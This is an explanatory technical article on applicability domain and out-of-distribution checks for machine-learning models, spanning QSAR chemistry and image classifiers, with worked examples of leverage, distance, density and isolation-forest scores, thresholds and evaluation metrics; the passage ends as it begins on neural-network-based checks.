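# Applicability domain checks for machine-learning models: how they work, what they cost and why they are skipped

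## What an applicability domain is

The applicability domain of a predictive model is the set of inputs for which a user can expect the model's predictions to reach a stated reliability. A domain check is any procedure that labels a single input as inside or outside that set. *Applicability domain of QSAR models* (Sushko, 2011) illustrates the need for such a check with a straight line fitted to a sine curve on the interval from −1 to 1. The line y = x fits well there because sin(x) is close to x when x is small. At x = 0.5 the line gives 0.5, where the true value is 0.479, and at x = 1 it is 0.16 too high. At x = 3 it gives 3, but the true value is 0.14. Nothing in the line's output shows that the prediction at 3 is unreliable, so a user has to learn from another source that the line's applicability domain is the interval from −1 to 1.

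The idea comes from computational chemistry, where quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) models predict a chemical's activity or toxicity from its structure. The modeller turns each molecule into descriptors, numbers such as its weight or its count of aromatic rings, and fits a model to molecules whose activity or toxicity has already been measured. Drug developers want such predictions before anyone has synthesised the compound, and regulators want them because they spare animal tests. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* explains that training sets cover only some kinds of structure, so a model is more reliable for new compounds that fall within those limits. Knowing these limits became pressing when the European Union's chemicals law, REACH, came into force in 2007, because it lets companies submit model predictions where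 experimental data are lacking, provided they can justify the model's validity. The OECD had already included a defined domain in the principles for validating such models that it adopted in 2004. Sushko complained that, in practice, chemists often decided by intuition whether a model applied to a new compound.

Sushko took the definition from a workshop of the European Centre for the Validation of Alternative Methods, which works on replacements for animal tests. The workshop's report, *Current status of methods for defining the applicability domain* (Netzeva, Worth and colleagues, 2005), defined the domain as "the response and chemical structure space" in which a model predicts with a given reliability. Structure space covers the kinds of molecule, and response space covers the range of values of the predicted property. The domain therefore depends on how reliable the predictions need to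 be for a given purpose. In the sine example, a user who tolerates an error of 0.16 can follow the line as far as x = 1, while one who tolerates only 0.02 must stop near x = 0.5.

The concept also applies beyond molecules. In *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024) started from a model at the drug maker GSK that predicts the yield of a vaccine batch from the oxygen, pressure and temperature in the fermenter. Raw materials and equipment change over time, but the model still produces estimates, and an estimate that is too high can lead to a vaccine shortage.

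### Resemblance and correctness

People use "inside the domain" to mean either that the input resembles the training data or that the prediction is likely to be right. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a separate set for each meaning. The in-distribution domain contains every input that comes from the same distribution as the training data. The model scope contains every input x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. Training a different network on the same data would probably change the model scope, but it would not change the in-distribution domain.

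In their image tests, they took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and brightened the test images step by step. At four times its original brightness, a photograph of a cat looked little like anything in the training set, but the network still labelled it a cat. The network mislabelled an unaltered photograph of a frog from the same source as the training images. A check based on resemblance to the training set would reject the correct cat label and accept the wrong frog label. Rejecting a correct label only makes the system less available, but accepting a wrong one makes it less safe.

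The same test shows how hard it is to say where resemblance to the training data ends. The network got 93.7% of the unaltered images right, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. There was no obvious step at which the images left the training distribution. Guérin and colleagues argue that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously inside it. Even for those, a correct prediction isn't guaranteed, because classifiers usually get some of their own training examples wrong, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out.

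Reliability can also vary among inputs from the same distribution. Sushko generated 1,000 artificial inputs with two descriptors, x1 and x2. The target was a straight-line function of x1 plus random noise that grew with x2. The best available model, the straight line itself, had a root mean square error (a measure of typical error) of 0.51 where x2 was below 0.3 and 0.77 where x2 was above it. A user with a strict accuracy requirement should treat the high-x2 inputs as outside the domain, even if they closely resemble the training data.

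The 2005 definition is about reliability, which is what users care about. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a check by the wrong predictions it catches, which anyone with labelled test data can count. Once the model is in use, the true answers are missing, but a program can still compute how closely a new input resembles the training data. Most checks therefore measure resemblance, or some other proxy, in the hope that it tracks reliability. Chemists are split in the same way. According to *A novel applicability domain technique for mapping predictive reliability*, their comparative studies try to separate either inliers from outliers or accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, and no measurement can settle whether a compound truly belongs inside the domain.

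### The four parts of a check

Every domain check combines a representation of the input, a score, a threshold and an action. *SIGMAP*, a tool that predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein called the sigma-1 receptor, clearly illustrates the first three.

- **Representation.** The tool encodes each molecule as a Morgan fingerprint, a list of the structural fragments found around its atoms.
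- **Score.** It computes the Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, between the new molecule's fingerprint and those of the training molecules.
- **Threshold.** Its developers computed the distances between all pairs of training molecules, kept those below the average, took the mean of the kept distances and added an allowance governed by an empirical cutoff. The result was 7.52, and the tool treats predictions beyond it as unreliable.
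- **Action.** Somebody still has to decide what happens to a molecule that scores above the threshold. European guidance on pesticide residues in food, *Guidance on the establishment of the residue definition for dietary risk assessment*, lets assessors use an out-of-domain prediction only as supporting information or as one part of the overall weight of evidence. Other systems abstain, which means that they decline to answer or pass the input to a person or another system.

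Each part can fail separately. If a fingerprint leaves out the feature that toxicity depends on, a dangerous molecule will look familiar, and changing the threshold can't fix that. The score only has to sort inputs by expected error. Sushko calls any such score a "distance to model" and stresses that it works on average. Compounds scoring between 0.5 and 0.6 should have smaller errors as a group than those between 0.6 and 0.7, but individual compounds will break the pattern. Khurshid and colleagues divide scores into novelty detection, which uses only the input, and confidence estimation, which also uses the model, for instance by measuring how much several versions of it disagree.

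Some tools report the score and let the user set the threshold. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* finds that chemists use both in-or-out verdicts and continuous distances, and that no method for producing either is universally accepted.

### Kinds of shift

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data. *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for the DataEval software library, factors the joint probability of inputs X and answers Y into P(Y | X) · P(X). If P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same, the result is covariate shift. This happens when a vehicle detector trained on clear daytime pictures is used in fog, because fog changes the pictures but not their correct labels. If P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same, the result is concept drift. The same picture now has a different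 correct label, perhaps because a new vehicle looks like an existing type but belongs in another class. A check that uses only inputs cannot detect pure concept drift, because the distribution of inputs has not changed.

A semantic shift brings in classes that the model has never learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cars from trucks that receives a picture of a dog. Both possible answers are wrong, so the input is certain to lie outside the model scope. Under covariate shift this is not certain, and researchers disagree about whether to count such inputs as outside. Guérin and colleagues use blurred and brightened photographs as outside inputs in their experiments, as many earlier papers did. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detectors, includes a "full-spectrum" test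 that counts covariate-shifted images of known classes as inside, on the grounds that a good system should cope with them. If cats are a known class, rejecting a blurred cat would therefore count as correct in the first kind of test and as an error in the second.

Researchers also grade semantic shifts by how much the new classes resemble the old ones, from near OOD (similar) to far OOD (dissimilar). For a model trained on CIFAR-10, *OODD* (2025), a paper that proposes a detection method, counts the everyday objects and animals of the CIFAR-100 collection as near OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers and surface textures as far OOD. The boundary is a convention, and papers draw it in different places. For models trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, *OODD* puts the plant and animal pictures of iNaturalist in the far group, while the survey *Recent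 Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) puts them in the near group. Two papers that report "near-OOD" results may therefore have tested different things.

All of these checks assess one input at a time. Drift monitoring tests whether a whole batch of recent inputs still follows the training distribution. DataEval offers both, and its nearest-neighbour tools for each use the average distance from a new sample to its closest neighbours in the training data. The OOD detector compares that distance with a fixed threshold to classify the sample. The drift detector runs a statistical test of whether the distances across the batch tend to exceed those among the training samples. A batch can pass this test with a few very unusual inputs in it, because the ordinary ones dilute them. Conversely, if half the training pictures showed a target and hardly any of the new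 ones do, the batch has changed (DataEval calls this label shift), although every picture in it may closely resemble the training data.

### Measuring a check

Suppose a check scores 100 inputs from inside the applicability domain and 20 from outside it, giving more unusual inputs higher scores. We can calculate the usual measures from these counts.

| Score | Inside inputs | Outside inputs |
|---|---|---|
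| Low | 60 | 4 |
| Middle | 35 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

Put the threshold between "middle" and "high". The check then rejects 5 inside inputs, and these are its false alarms. It accepts the other 95, along with 8 of the 20 outside inputs. FPR95 is the share of outside inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of inside inputs, so here it is 8/20, or 40%. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the system answers. If it abstains on everything the check rejects, coverage is 103/120, about 86%. (In conformal prediction, a method for building prediction intervals, "coverage" means the share of true values that fall inside the interval; "interval coverage" is the safer name for that.)

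AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random outside input scores as more unusual than a random inside one, with ties counting half. The table gives 20 × 100 = 2,000 pairs of outside and inside inputs. Each of the 12 high-scoring outside inputs scores above 95 inside inputs and ties with 5, which contributes 12 × 97.5 = 1,170. The 4 in the middle each score above 60 and tie with 35, which contributes 4 × 77.5 = 310. The 4 low ones each tie with 60, which contributes 4 × 30 = 120. The AUROC is therefore 1,600/2,000 = 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

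A check can have a respectable-sounding AUROC of 0.80 and still let through two outside inputs in five. *OODD* reports a similar gap for the energy score, an established baseline computed from a classifier's raw outputs, on a network trained on ImageNet-1K. The AUROC was 0.895 for far OOD inputs and 0.759 for near ones. At a threshold that kept 95% of the inside images, the share of OOD images let through (the FPR95) was 38.4% for far inputs and 68.6% for near ones.

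Neither measure depends on how common outside inputs are, so a user has to supply that figure separately. In the table, 8 of the 103 answered inputs, or about 8%, lie outside the domain. If there were 200 outside inputs instead of 20 and the FPR95 stayed the same, the system would answer 80 of them along with the 95 inside ones, and 46% of the answered inputs would lie outside the domain.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "positive". *OpenOOD* (2022), the earlier version of the benchmark, treats inside inputs as the positives, so a "false positive" is an outside input that the detector accepts. Guérin and colleagues use the term for a valid input that the monitor rejects.

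### Two vocabularies

Chemists and machine-learning researchers developed their checks largely apart and named the same things differently.

| In QSAR work | In machine learning | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Query compound | Test sample | The input under examination |
| Descriptors, fingerprints | Features, embeddings | The representation |
| Distance to model, applicability domain measure | OOD score, detection score | The score |
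| Outside the applicability domain | Out-of-distribution, or out-of-model-scope | The negative verdict |
| Applicability domain | In-distribution domain, or model scope | The set of acceptable inputs |

The last two rows do not match exactly. "Applicability domain" covers both whether an input resembles the training data and whether the model's prediction is correct. Machine learning now has separate terms for these, although many papers still use "OOD" for either.

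Safety engineers use another boundary, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which a system's designers intend it to work, such as weather, place and time of day. The designers specify these conditions before anyone trains a model. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) apply all three ideas to software that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. They propose reserving "OOD" for inputs that meet the specification but differ from the training data. For example, a runway detector approved for clear daylight might receive an image taken in clear daylight of a runway whose surroundings are unlike any in its training images.

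## Checks that measure distance from the training data

The oldest domain checks only compare a new input's descriptor values with those of the training inputs. They don't use the model, so one check can serve every model trained on the same data. The simpler checks draw a single boundary around all the training inputs. Later ones count the training inputs near the new input.

### Ranges and convex hulls

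A range check, or bounding box, records the smallest and largest training value of each descriptor. It accepts a new input x if min_j ≤ x_j ≤ max_j for every descriptor j, and otherwise rejects it.

Suppose the training molecules weigh between 50 and 500 units and have between 3 and 35 atoms other than hydrogen. Iodoform weighs 394 units and has only four such atoms, three of them heavy iodine atoms, so it falls within both ranges. Yet a typical training molecule of that weight would have 25 or 30 such atoms, and the set may contain nothing like iodoform. The corners of the box are often empty. *On the Development of Descriptor-Based Machine Learning Models for Thermodynamic Properties* (Trinh, Lasala and colleagues, 2023) describes a partial remedy. It replaces the descriptors with their principal components, uncorrelated combinations of the descriptors, and draws the box around those.

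The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, so it can exclude corners that a bounding box would include. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. An input x lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of training points, x = Σ w_i x_i, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. A linear program can check whether such weights exist without constructing the hull.

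The hull can still contain large regions with no data. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training points arranged in a circle. The hull is the whole disc, so the check accepts an input at the centre, even though that is the point in the disc farthest from any training data.

With many descriptors, the hull has the opposite fault and rejects almost everything. If a new input comes from the same distribution as n training inputs, its value on any one descriptor is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, so the chance that it falls within the training range is (n − 1)/(n + 1). For p independent descriptors, the chance that the input falls inside the box is that fraction to the power p. With 1,000 training inputs, this chance is 98% for 10 descriptors, 82% for 100 and 0.7%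 for 2,500. The hull lies within the box, so it accepts even fewer inputs.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used an older theorem to show how much smaller the hull is. If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only when there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d training points. At d = 100 that is about 11 trillion. In their tests on photographs, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell towards zero as they used more pixels. Image classifiers still do well on such test images. In high dimensions, then, new inputs normally lie outside the hull, and knowing that one does is very little help in judging whether the prediction is right.

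### Leverage and Mahalanobis distance

Leverage measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data. It comes from linear regression, where a training point's leverage is the amount by which its own fitted value moves when its measured value rises by one unit. Let X be a matrix with one row for each training input and one column for each descriptor, plus a column of ones for the intercept. The leverage of a new input x is

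h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

The leverages of the n training inputs add up to p + 1, so their average is (p + 1)/n. The usual threshold, or warning value, is three times that average, h* = 3(p + 1)/n.

With one descriptor the formula reduces to 1/n plus the squared distance from the mean, divided by the sum of those squared distances over the training data. Take ten training points at x = 1, 2, ..., 10. Their mean is 5.5 and the sum of squares is 82.5, so

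h(x) = 0.1 + (x − 5.5)²/82.5, and h* = 3 × 2/10 = 0.6.

The check accepts every input from x = −0.9 to x = 11.9. An input at x = 11 scores 0.47 and passes, although it lies beyond the training range, while one at x = 12 scores 0.61 and is classed as outside the domain.

If five of the points are instead at x = 1 and the other five at x = 10, the mean is still 5.5, but the sum of squares rises to 202.5. Each training point then has a leverage of 0.2, while an input at 5.5, in the middle of the gap, scores 0.1. That is the lowest value the formula can give, even though the model has no training data near that input. The outer limits also widen to −4.6 and 15.6.

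The Mahalanobis distance is closely related. If μ is the mean of the training inputs and S their covariance matrix, which records how the descriptors vary together, then

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ)).

For a model with an intercept and n training examples, leverage h and Mahalanobis distance D are related by h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1), so they rank inputs in the same order. Unlike straight-line distance, both account for correlation between descriptors. Suppose that weight and atom count, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.9. One molecule is two standard deviations above the mean on both. Another, which resembles iodoform, is two above on weight and two below on atom count. Both have a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the centre, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.05 and 8.94. If the descriptors follow a normal distribution, 95% of inputs like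 the training data have a D² below 5.99. With that cutoff, the first molecule passes with a D² of 4.2 and the second fails with 80.

Both measures assume that the training data form one cloud around one centre, so they go wrong when the data form two clusters. They also need the inverse of a matrix. Redundant descriptors make the inverse unstable, and it doesn't exist when there are more descriptors than training inputs. With 1,785 molecules and 2,506 descriptors, Trinh and colleagues got numerical errors and had to leave leverage out of their comparison.

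Chemists often display leverage in a Williams plot, which has each molecule's leverage on the horizontal axis and its standardised residual on the vertical axis. The standardised residual is the prediction error divided by the standard deviation of the errors on the training data. A vertical line at h* and horizontal lines at −3 and 3 divide the plot.

| | Leverage up to h* | Leverage above h* |
|---|---|---|
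| Residual between −3 and 3 | Inside and well predicted | Outside, but the model extends to it correctly |
| Residual beyond −3 or 3 | Inside and badly predicted, perhaps because of a faulty measurement | Outside and badly predicted |

Modellers can draw this plot only for molecules whose true values they know. For a new molecule, they know only its horizontal position.

Even for chemicals inside its domain, a model may be much less accurate than it was in training. *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* (Hou, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict how strongly chemicals bind to a protein that carries thyroid hormone in the blood. The models used 25 descriptors and 1,001 training chemicals, which gives an h* of 0.078. By that threshold, 97.5% of the 199 test chemicals and 96.0% of the 299 validation chemicals were inside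 the domain. But the best model by R² explained 89% of the variation in binding among the training chemicals, 58% among the test chemicals and 55% among the validation chemicals. Only about 17 chemicals in the test and validation sets were outside the domain, so they are unlikely to explain the drop unless their errors were enormous. A more likely cause is overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data, and no measure of resemblance to that data can detect this. For a new chemical inside the domain, the model's accuracy on the test chemicals inside the domain is a better guide than its accuracy in training.

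### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour check computes the distance from the new input to every training input, rather than to their centre, and keeps the smallest distance or the average of the k smallest. It still works when the training data form two clusters, because an input in the gap between them is far from both.

To set the threshold, a modeller can compute the same distance for each training input, leaving out that input itself, and see how large it usually is. Suppose the training distances have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A new molecule at a distance of 0.58 then has a z-score of (0.58 − 0.40)/0.10 = 1.8. If the distances are normally distributed, about 3.6% of them are at least that large. With a 5% cutoff, the molecule is therefore outside the applicability domain, as is any molecule at a distance above about 0.56.

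The 5% false-alarm rate assumes that the distances are normally distributed. Distances cannot be negative and often have a long upper tail, in which case the rule raises more than 5% false alarms. The modeller can avoid the assumption by setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training distances. Both rules still apply one threshold to the whole descriptor space, so in regions with few training molecules, the check may reject molecules that the model handles well. Schultz and colleagues also point out that distance measures can treat an input beside a single stray training point almost like one surrounded by many.

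The modeller also has to choose how to measure distance. For molecules, a common choice is the Tanimoto distance, which is one minus the fraction of the two molecules' distinct structural fragments that appear in both. If one molecule has 30 fragments, another has 36 and they share 24, there are 42 different fragments, and the distance is 1 − 24/42 = 0.43. *GenoITS* (Vallés-Pardo, Serrano-Candelas and colleagues, 2024), a tool that predicts whether chemicals damage DNA, accepts a molecule by this measure if its distance to at least one training molecule is below 0.472 (the paper's threshold is a similarity above 0.528).

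Distances become less informative as the number of descriptors grows. If two random inputs have p independent descriptors, each with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between them averages about √(2p), but its standard deviation stays close to 1 however large p is. That standard deviation is about 23% of the average distance with 10 descriptors and 1.4% with 2,500, where the nearest training input is barely nearer than the farthest. The effect is weaker when descriptors are correlated, because they amount to fewer independent ones. Modellers usually reduce the number of descriptors before computing distances.

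### Density and isolation

Density methods estimate how thickly the training data lie around the new input. Kernel density estimation places a small bump, the kernel, on each training point and adds the bumps up. The width of the bumps is the bandwidth. Schultz and colleagues turn the result into a score between 0 and 1:

d(x) = 1 − KDE(x) / max KDE(a),

where the maximum runs over all training points a. A score of 0 means that x lies where the training data are thickest. They first rescale every descriptor to the same spread, because a single bandwidth has to serve all of them. Their kernel, the Epanechnikov kernel, falls to exactly zero one bandwidth away from its centre, so an input with no training point within that distance scores exactly 1.

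In the earlier example, with five points at x = 1 and five at x = 10, a bandwidth of 2 gives a score of d = 0 at x = 1. At x = 2, half a bandwidth away, the kernel has fallen to three quarters of its height, so d = 0.25. At x = 5.5, in the empty middle, no kernel extends that far and d = 1, the highest possible score, although leverage was lowest there.

The result depends heavily on the bandwidth. If it is too narrow, every new input scores 1, and if it is too wide, the gap fills up again. Adding descriptors makes the problem worse, because a fixed number of training points leaves most of a high-dimensional space empty. Trinh and colleagues write that applications often stop at three dimensions. But Schultz and colleagues got useful results with 25 or more descriptors, perhaps because the density only has to rank inputs roughly correctly for a check to work. On one dataset, they raised the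 number of descriptors from 25 to 1,000. The F1 score, a measure of classification quality explained below, was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 descriptors than with the larger sets.

An isolation forest uses neither distance nor density. It builds many trees, and each tree repeatedly picks a random descriptor and a random value at which to split the data, until every training point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual points need few splits. With training points at 1 to 10 and one more at 100, the first split falls somewhere between 1 and 100, and with a probability of 91% it lands above 10 and isolates the odd point at once. The score is

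s(x) = 2^(−E(x)/c),

where E(x) is the average number of splits along the path of x and c is the number expected for an ordinary point. For trees built on 256 points, c is about 10.2. An input that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes only 4 scores 0.76.

The method works with thousands of descriptors, but its score doesn't reflect how far an input lies outside the training range. Every split lies between the smallest and largest training values, so an input above the largest value always falls on the upper side. In the example with ten training points from 1 to 10, inputs at x = 12 and x = 1,000 take the same path as the training point at x = 10 and get the same score. Any threshold that accepts that training point therefore also accepts x = 1,000. Leverage or a simple range check would reject x = 1,000, so it makes sense to run one of them alongside the forest.

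### Thresholds by convention

All of these scores are continuous, so someone has to choose a cutoff. For leverage, the factor of 3 is a rule of thumb, and some modellers use 2.5. The difference is visible with the ten training points at 1 to 10.

| Rule | Threshold | Accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptor range | None | 1 to 10 |
| Leverage, 3(p + 1)/n | 0.6 | −0.9 to 11.9 |
| Leverage, 2.5(p + 1)/n | 0.5 | −0.2 to 11.2 |
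| Leverage on centred data without an intercept, 3p/n | 0.3 | 0.5 to 10.5 |

The last row also sets the threshold at "three times the average leverage", but it leaves out the intercept, which lowers both the leverage of each point and the average. This noticeably narrows the accepted interval with one descriptor but would hardly matter with 20. Trinh and colleagues regard the threshold as a compromise between the size of the domain and the reliability of the predictions inside it, and they doubt that a sharp boundary between reliable and unreliable predictions exists.

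The tool from Vallés-Pardo and colleagues runs four checks and counts a molecule as inside the domain if it passes any one of them. They reason that the checks assess different things, and they tell the user which ones the molecule passed. The four are the Tanimoto check, leverage with a threshold of 3p/n, descriptor ranges, and a Euclidean check that compares the molecule's greatest distance to any training molecule with the greatest distance between any two training molecules.

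Under this rule, a molecule is inside the domain if it passes any one of the four checks. Iodoform, in the earlier example, would be inside because it passes the range check, whatever its leverage. One remote training molecule can also raise the Euclidean threshold enough to admit others that are far from the rest of the data. If each check wrongly accepted 20% of outside molecules, and their errors were independent, the combination would accept 59% of them. Requiring a molecule to pass all four checks causes the opposite problem. If each check wrongly rejected 10% of inside molecules, again independently, together they would reject 34%. The errors of real checks overlap, so the true figures would be less extreme, but the choice between "any" and "all" can matter more than the choice of method.

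The tool's response to out-of-domain predictions is more careful than the threshold it uses to identify them. The software checks whether such a prediction could change the overall verdict on the chemical and, if so, alerts the user that a laboratory test is necessary.

### Thresholds from observed errors

Schultz and colleagues set the threshold for d by measuring where the model fails on data it has not seen, rather than by convention. Their procedure has five steps.

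1. Hold out part of the data. In some rounds this is a random fifth. In others it is a whole cluster of similar materials, so that the held-out materials differ from the remaining ones.
2. Train the model on the rest, fit the density to the same data, and compute d for every held-out material.
3. Label each held-out material as inside or outside according to how well the model did.
4. Pool the results of many rounds and try different thresholds. For each one, compute the precision (the share of accepted materials that really are inside) and the recall (the share of inside materials that the check accepts).
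5. Keep the threshold with the highest F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

After that, checking a new material only requires calculating its d. The clusters in step 2 matter because random held-out materials resemble the training data too closely to show what happens outside the domain. The procedure fails on data that do not separate into distinct clusters.

Step 3 requires a definition of "outside", and there is no agreed one, so they tried four.

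- **Chemistry.** Experts label groups of materials. For a model trained mostly on steels, copper and aluminium alloys are outside.
- **Single errors.** A material is outside if the model's error is at least as large as the average distance of the training values from their mean. Always guessing the mean would do about as well.
- **Group errors.** They sort the held-out materials by d into ten groups of similar size. A group is outside if its root mean square error is at least the standard deviation of the training values, which is again roughly what guessing the mean would achieve.
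- **Group uncertainty.** A group is outside if the model's stated error margins fit the actual errors no better than a crude margin that is the same for every material.

The definition based on single errors is the noisiest, because a poor model is sometimes right by luck and a good one is sometimes wrong. It is also the only error-based definition that does not use d to form the groups.

They tested the method with four kinds of model on five datasets, which gave 20 combinations. One dataset was artificial, and the other four contained measured or computed properties, including the strength of steels and the temperatures at which materials become superconducting. With the chemical labels, which need no model, F1 ranged from 0.71 to 1.00. With labels based on single errors, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.95 and exceeded 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations.

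These scores look better than they are. In seven of the 20 combinations, the recall was 1.00 and the precision equalled the share of inside materials in the pool, as they would for a check that accepted everything. For a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on irradiated steels, 74% of the held-out cases were inside. Accepting all of them gives a precision of 0.74, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.85, exactly the reported result. A high F1 is therefore weak evidence that a check works when most materials are inside. The area under the curve of precision against recall is more informative because it covers all thresholds. It exceeded the share of inside materials in all 20 combinations, by between 0.08 and 0.48. The score d therefore carries information about errors, but choosing the threshold with the highest F1 sometimes discards it.

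For such cases, Schultz and colleagues suggest instead setting a minimum precision and accepting whatever recall results. On their data for impurities that diffuse through metals, the F1 threshold for the chemical labels gave a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.80. Requiring a precision of 0.95 lowered the threshold to 0.45 and the recall to 0.20, so the check would reject four out of five materials that belong inside the domain. For single errors, the best threshold was 1.00, to two decimals, in 18 of the 20 combinations. At a threshold of exactly 1, the check accepts any material with at least one training material within a bandwidth, much like a nearest-neighbour check.

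Group errors gave a perfect F1 in 16 of the 20 combinations. This result is weaker than it sounds, because if the average error rises steadily from one group to the next, some threshold will always separate the good groups from the bad ones, and the same groups are used both to choose the threshold and to grade it. The paper warns that its grouping may explain the perfect scores and that the threshold may be overfitted. Group uncertainty gave a perfect F1 in nine combinations and did worse than accepting everything in two.

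The method also makes the required reliability explicit. On the artificial data, tightening the limit on single errors to a quarter of its original value moved the threshold for a random forest from 1.00 to 0.74, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.73. Tightening the limit to a hundredth of its original value reduced the precision to 0.19. Almost every prediction then exceeded the limit, and the few that met it did so largely by chance, which distance from the training data cannot predict.

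Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*, built these thresholds into 33 publicly hosted models of materials. Every prediction comes with two inside-or-outside labels, one based on group errors and one on group uncertainty. The labels can disagree. For example, a model's predictions may be accurate for a material when their error margins are not, and a user who needs only the prediction could still accept it.

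### Comparing the methods

*Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (2012) applied the classical descriptor methods to datasets from published QSAR models. It found that both the method and the threshold strongly affected which test compounds fell outside the domain. The reported share of compounds within a model's domain therefore means little unless the modeller also names the method and the threshold.

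Trinh and colleagues compared three scores on their 1,785 molecules, using a model that predicts the enthalpy of formation, a measure of the energy stored in a compound. The first score came from the isolation forest. For the second, they compressed the 2,506 descriptors into a two-dimensional map that keeps similar molecules together, and took each molecule's average distance to its three nearest neighbours on the map. For the third, they trained a random forest to predict the enthalpy and measured how much its trees' predictions varied for each molecule. For each score, they removed the molecules with the highest values, split the rest into training and test sets, and trained a linear model. Removing 30% of the molecules cut the average test error by a factor of 2.5 with the random forest score, 1.6 with the isolation forest and 1.1 with the map.

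The disagreement score had an advantage because it used the enthalpies as well as the descriptors. For this property, it also tended to remove molecules with extreme enthalpies, which are hard to predict. Because the removal came before the split into training and test sets, the test set lost these molecules too. The experiment shows that the score finds molecules on which this kind of model does badly, but not how much of the improvement came from cleaner training data and how much from an easier test.

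The same study found that whether a molecule counts as an outlier depends on the rest of the data. Once the most unusual molecules were removed, others that had looked ordinary scored as outliers, because the few molecules similar to them were gone. The score also did not closely match prediction error. Some molecules with very high scores were predicted accurately, and several of the worst predictions were for molecules with middling scores.

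Khurshid and colleagues compared more methods, using seven kinds of regression model and five public datasets about house prices, the energy efficiency of buildings, shellfish and red wine. They sorted the test inputs from most to least familiar and tracked the running average of the error down the list. Their main result is the coverage each score reaches before the running average exceeds a fixed limit, which they set by judgement at the 25th percentile of the running averages. The table gives the coverage averaged over all models and datasets.

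| Score | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among copies of the model trained on resampled data | 62.1% |
| Leverage | 47.9% |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | 46.1% |
| Average distance to the five nearest neighbours | 46.1% |
| Distance to the single nearest neighbour | 25.3% |
| Angle to the five nearest neighbours (cosine) | 22.9% |

Disagreement again performed best. Among the distance scores, using five neighbours worked much better than using one, probably because a single stray training point can no longer make an input seem familiar. Leverage did as well as the neighbour distances, even though it assumes the training data have a single centre.

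The averages hide large differences between datasets. On Californian house prices, leverage allowed 67.6% coverage and disagreement only 47.8%. On the energy efficiency of buildings, leverage allowed 26.7% and disagreement 74.8%. A modeller who picked a method by its average ranking could easily choose the wrong one, and would do better to repeat the test on their own data.

Khurshid and colleagues also report an area score, which adds up the gaps between the smoothed error curve and the model's average error. Disagreement again scored highest, at 0.94, compared with 0.53 for the best distance score. But the formula ignores the sign of each gap, so a score that ranked the errors in exactly reverse order would get the same area as one that ranked them correctly.

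The two later comparisons also provide limited evidence about inputs far from the training data. Khurshid and colleagues tested on a random 30% of each dataset, and Trinh and colleagues drew their training and test molecules from one collection. Most test inputs therefore resembled the training data, so the comparisons mainly measured how well the scores separated easy cases from hard ones among familiar inputs. A distance check that does this poorly may still be good at rejecting a molecule unlike anything in the training set.

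## Checks that use a neural network's own outputs and features

A chemist can describe molecules with a few dozen chosen descriptors and use these to measure the distance between molecules. A photograph comes only as pixel values, and the distance between two photographs' pixel values is a poor guide to whether they show similar things. For example, suppose a 32 × 32 image shows vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). Moving the stripes one pixel to the side leaves the pattern the same but switches the colour of every pixel, so the straight-line distance between the two images is √1,024 = 32, the largest possible. A blank grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, is only 16 away from the original. A nearest-neighbour check that compared pixels with the original would therefore treat the blank image as more familiar than the shifted stripes.

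A trained network supplies better descriptors. An image classifier processes a picture in layers, and the last layer but one produces a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, the features h(x). Training pushes pictures of the same class towards similar features, wherever the object stands in the frame. The final layer turns the features into one number per class, the logit, by f(x) = Wh(x) + b, where W and b are learned weights. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

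p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

A check can use the network's probabilities, logits or features. Most of the methods below are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained network without retraining it.

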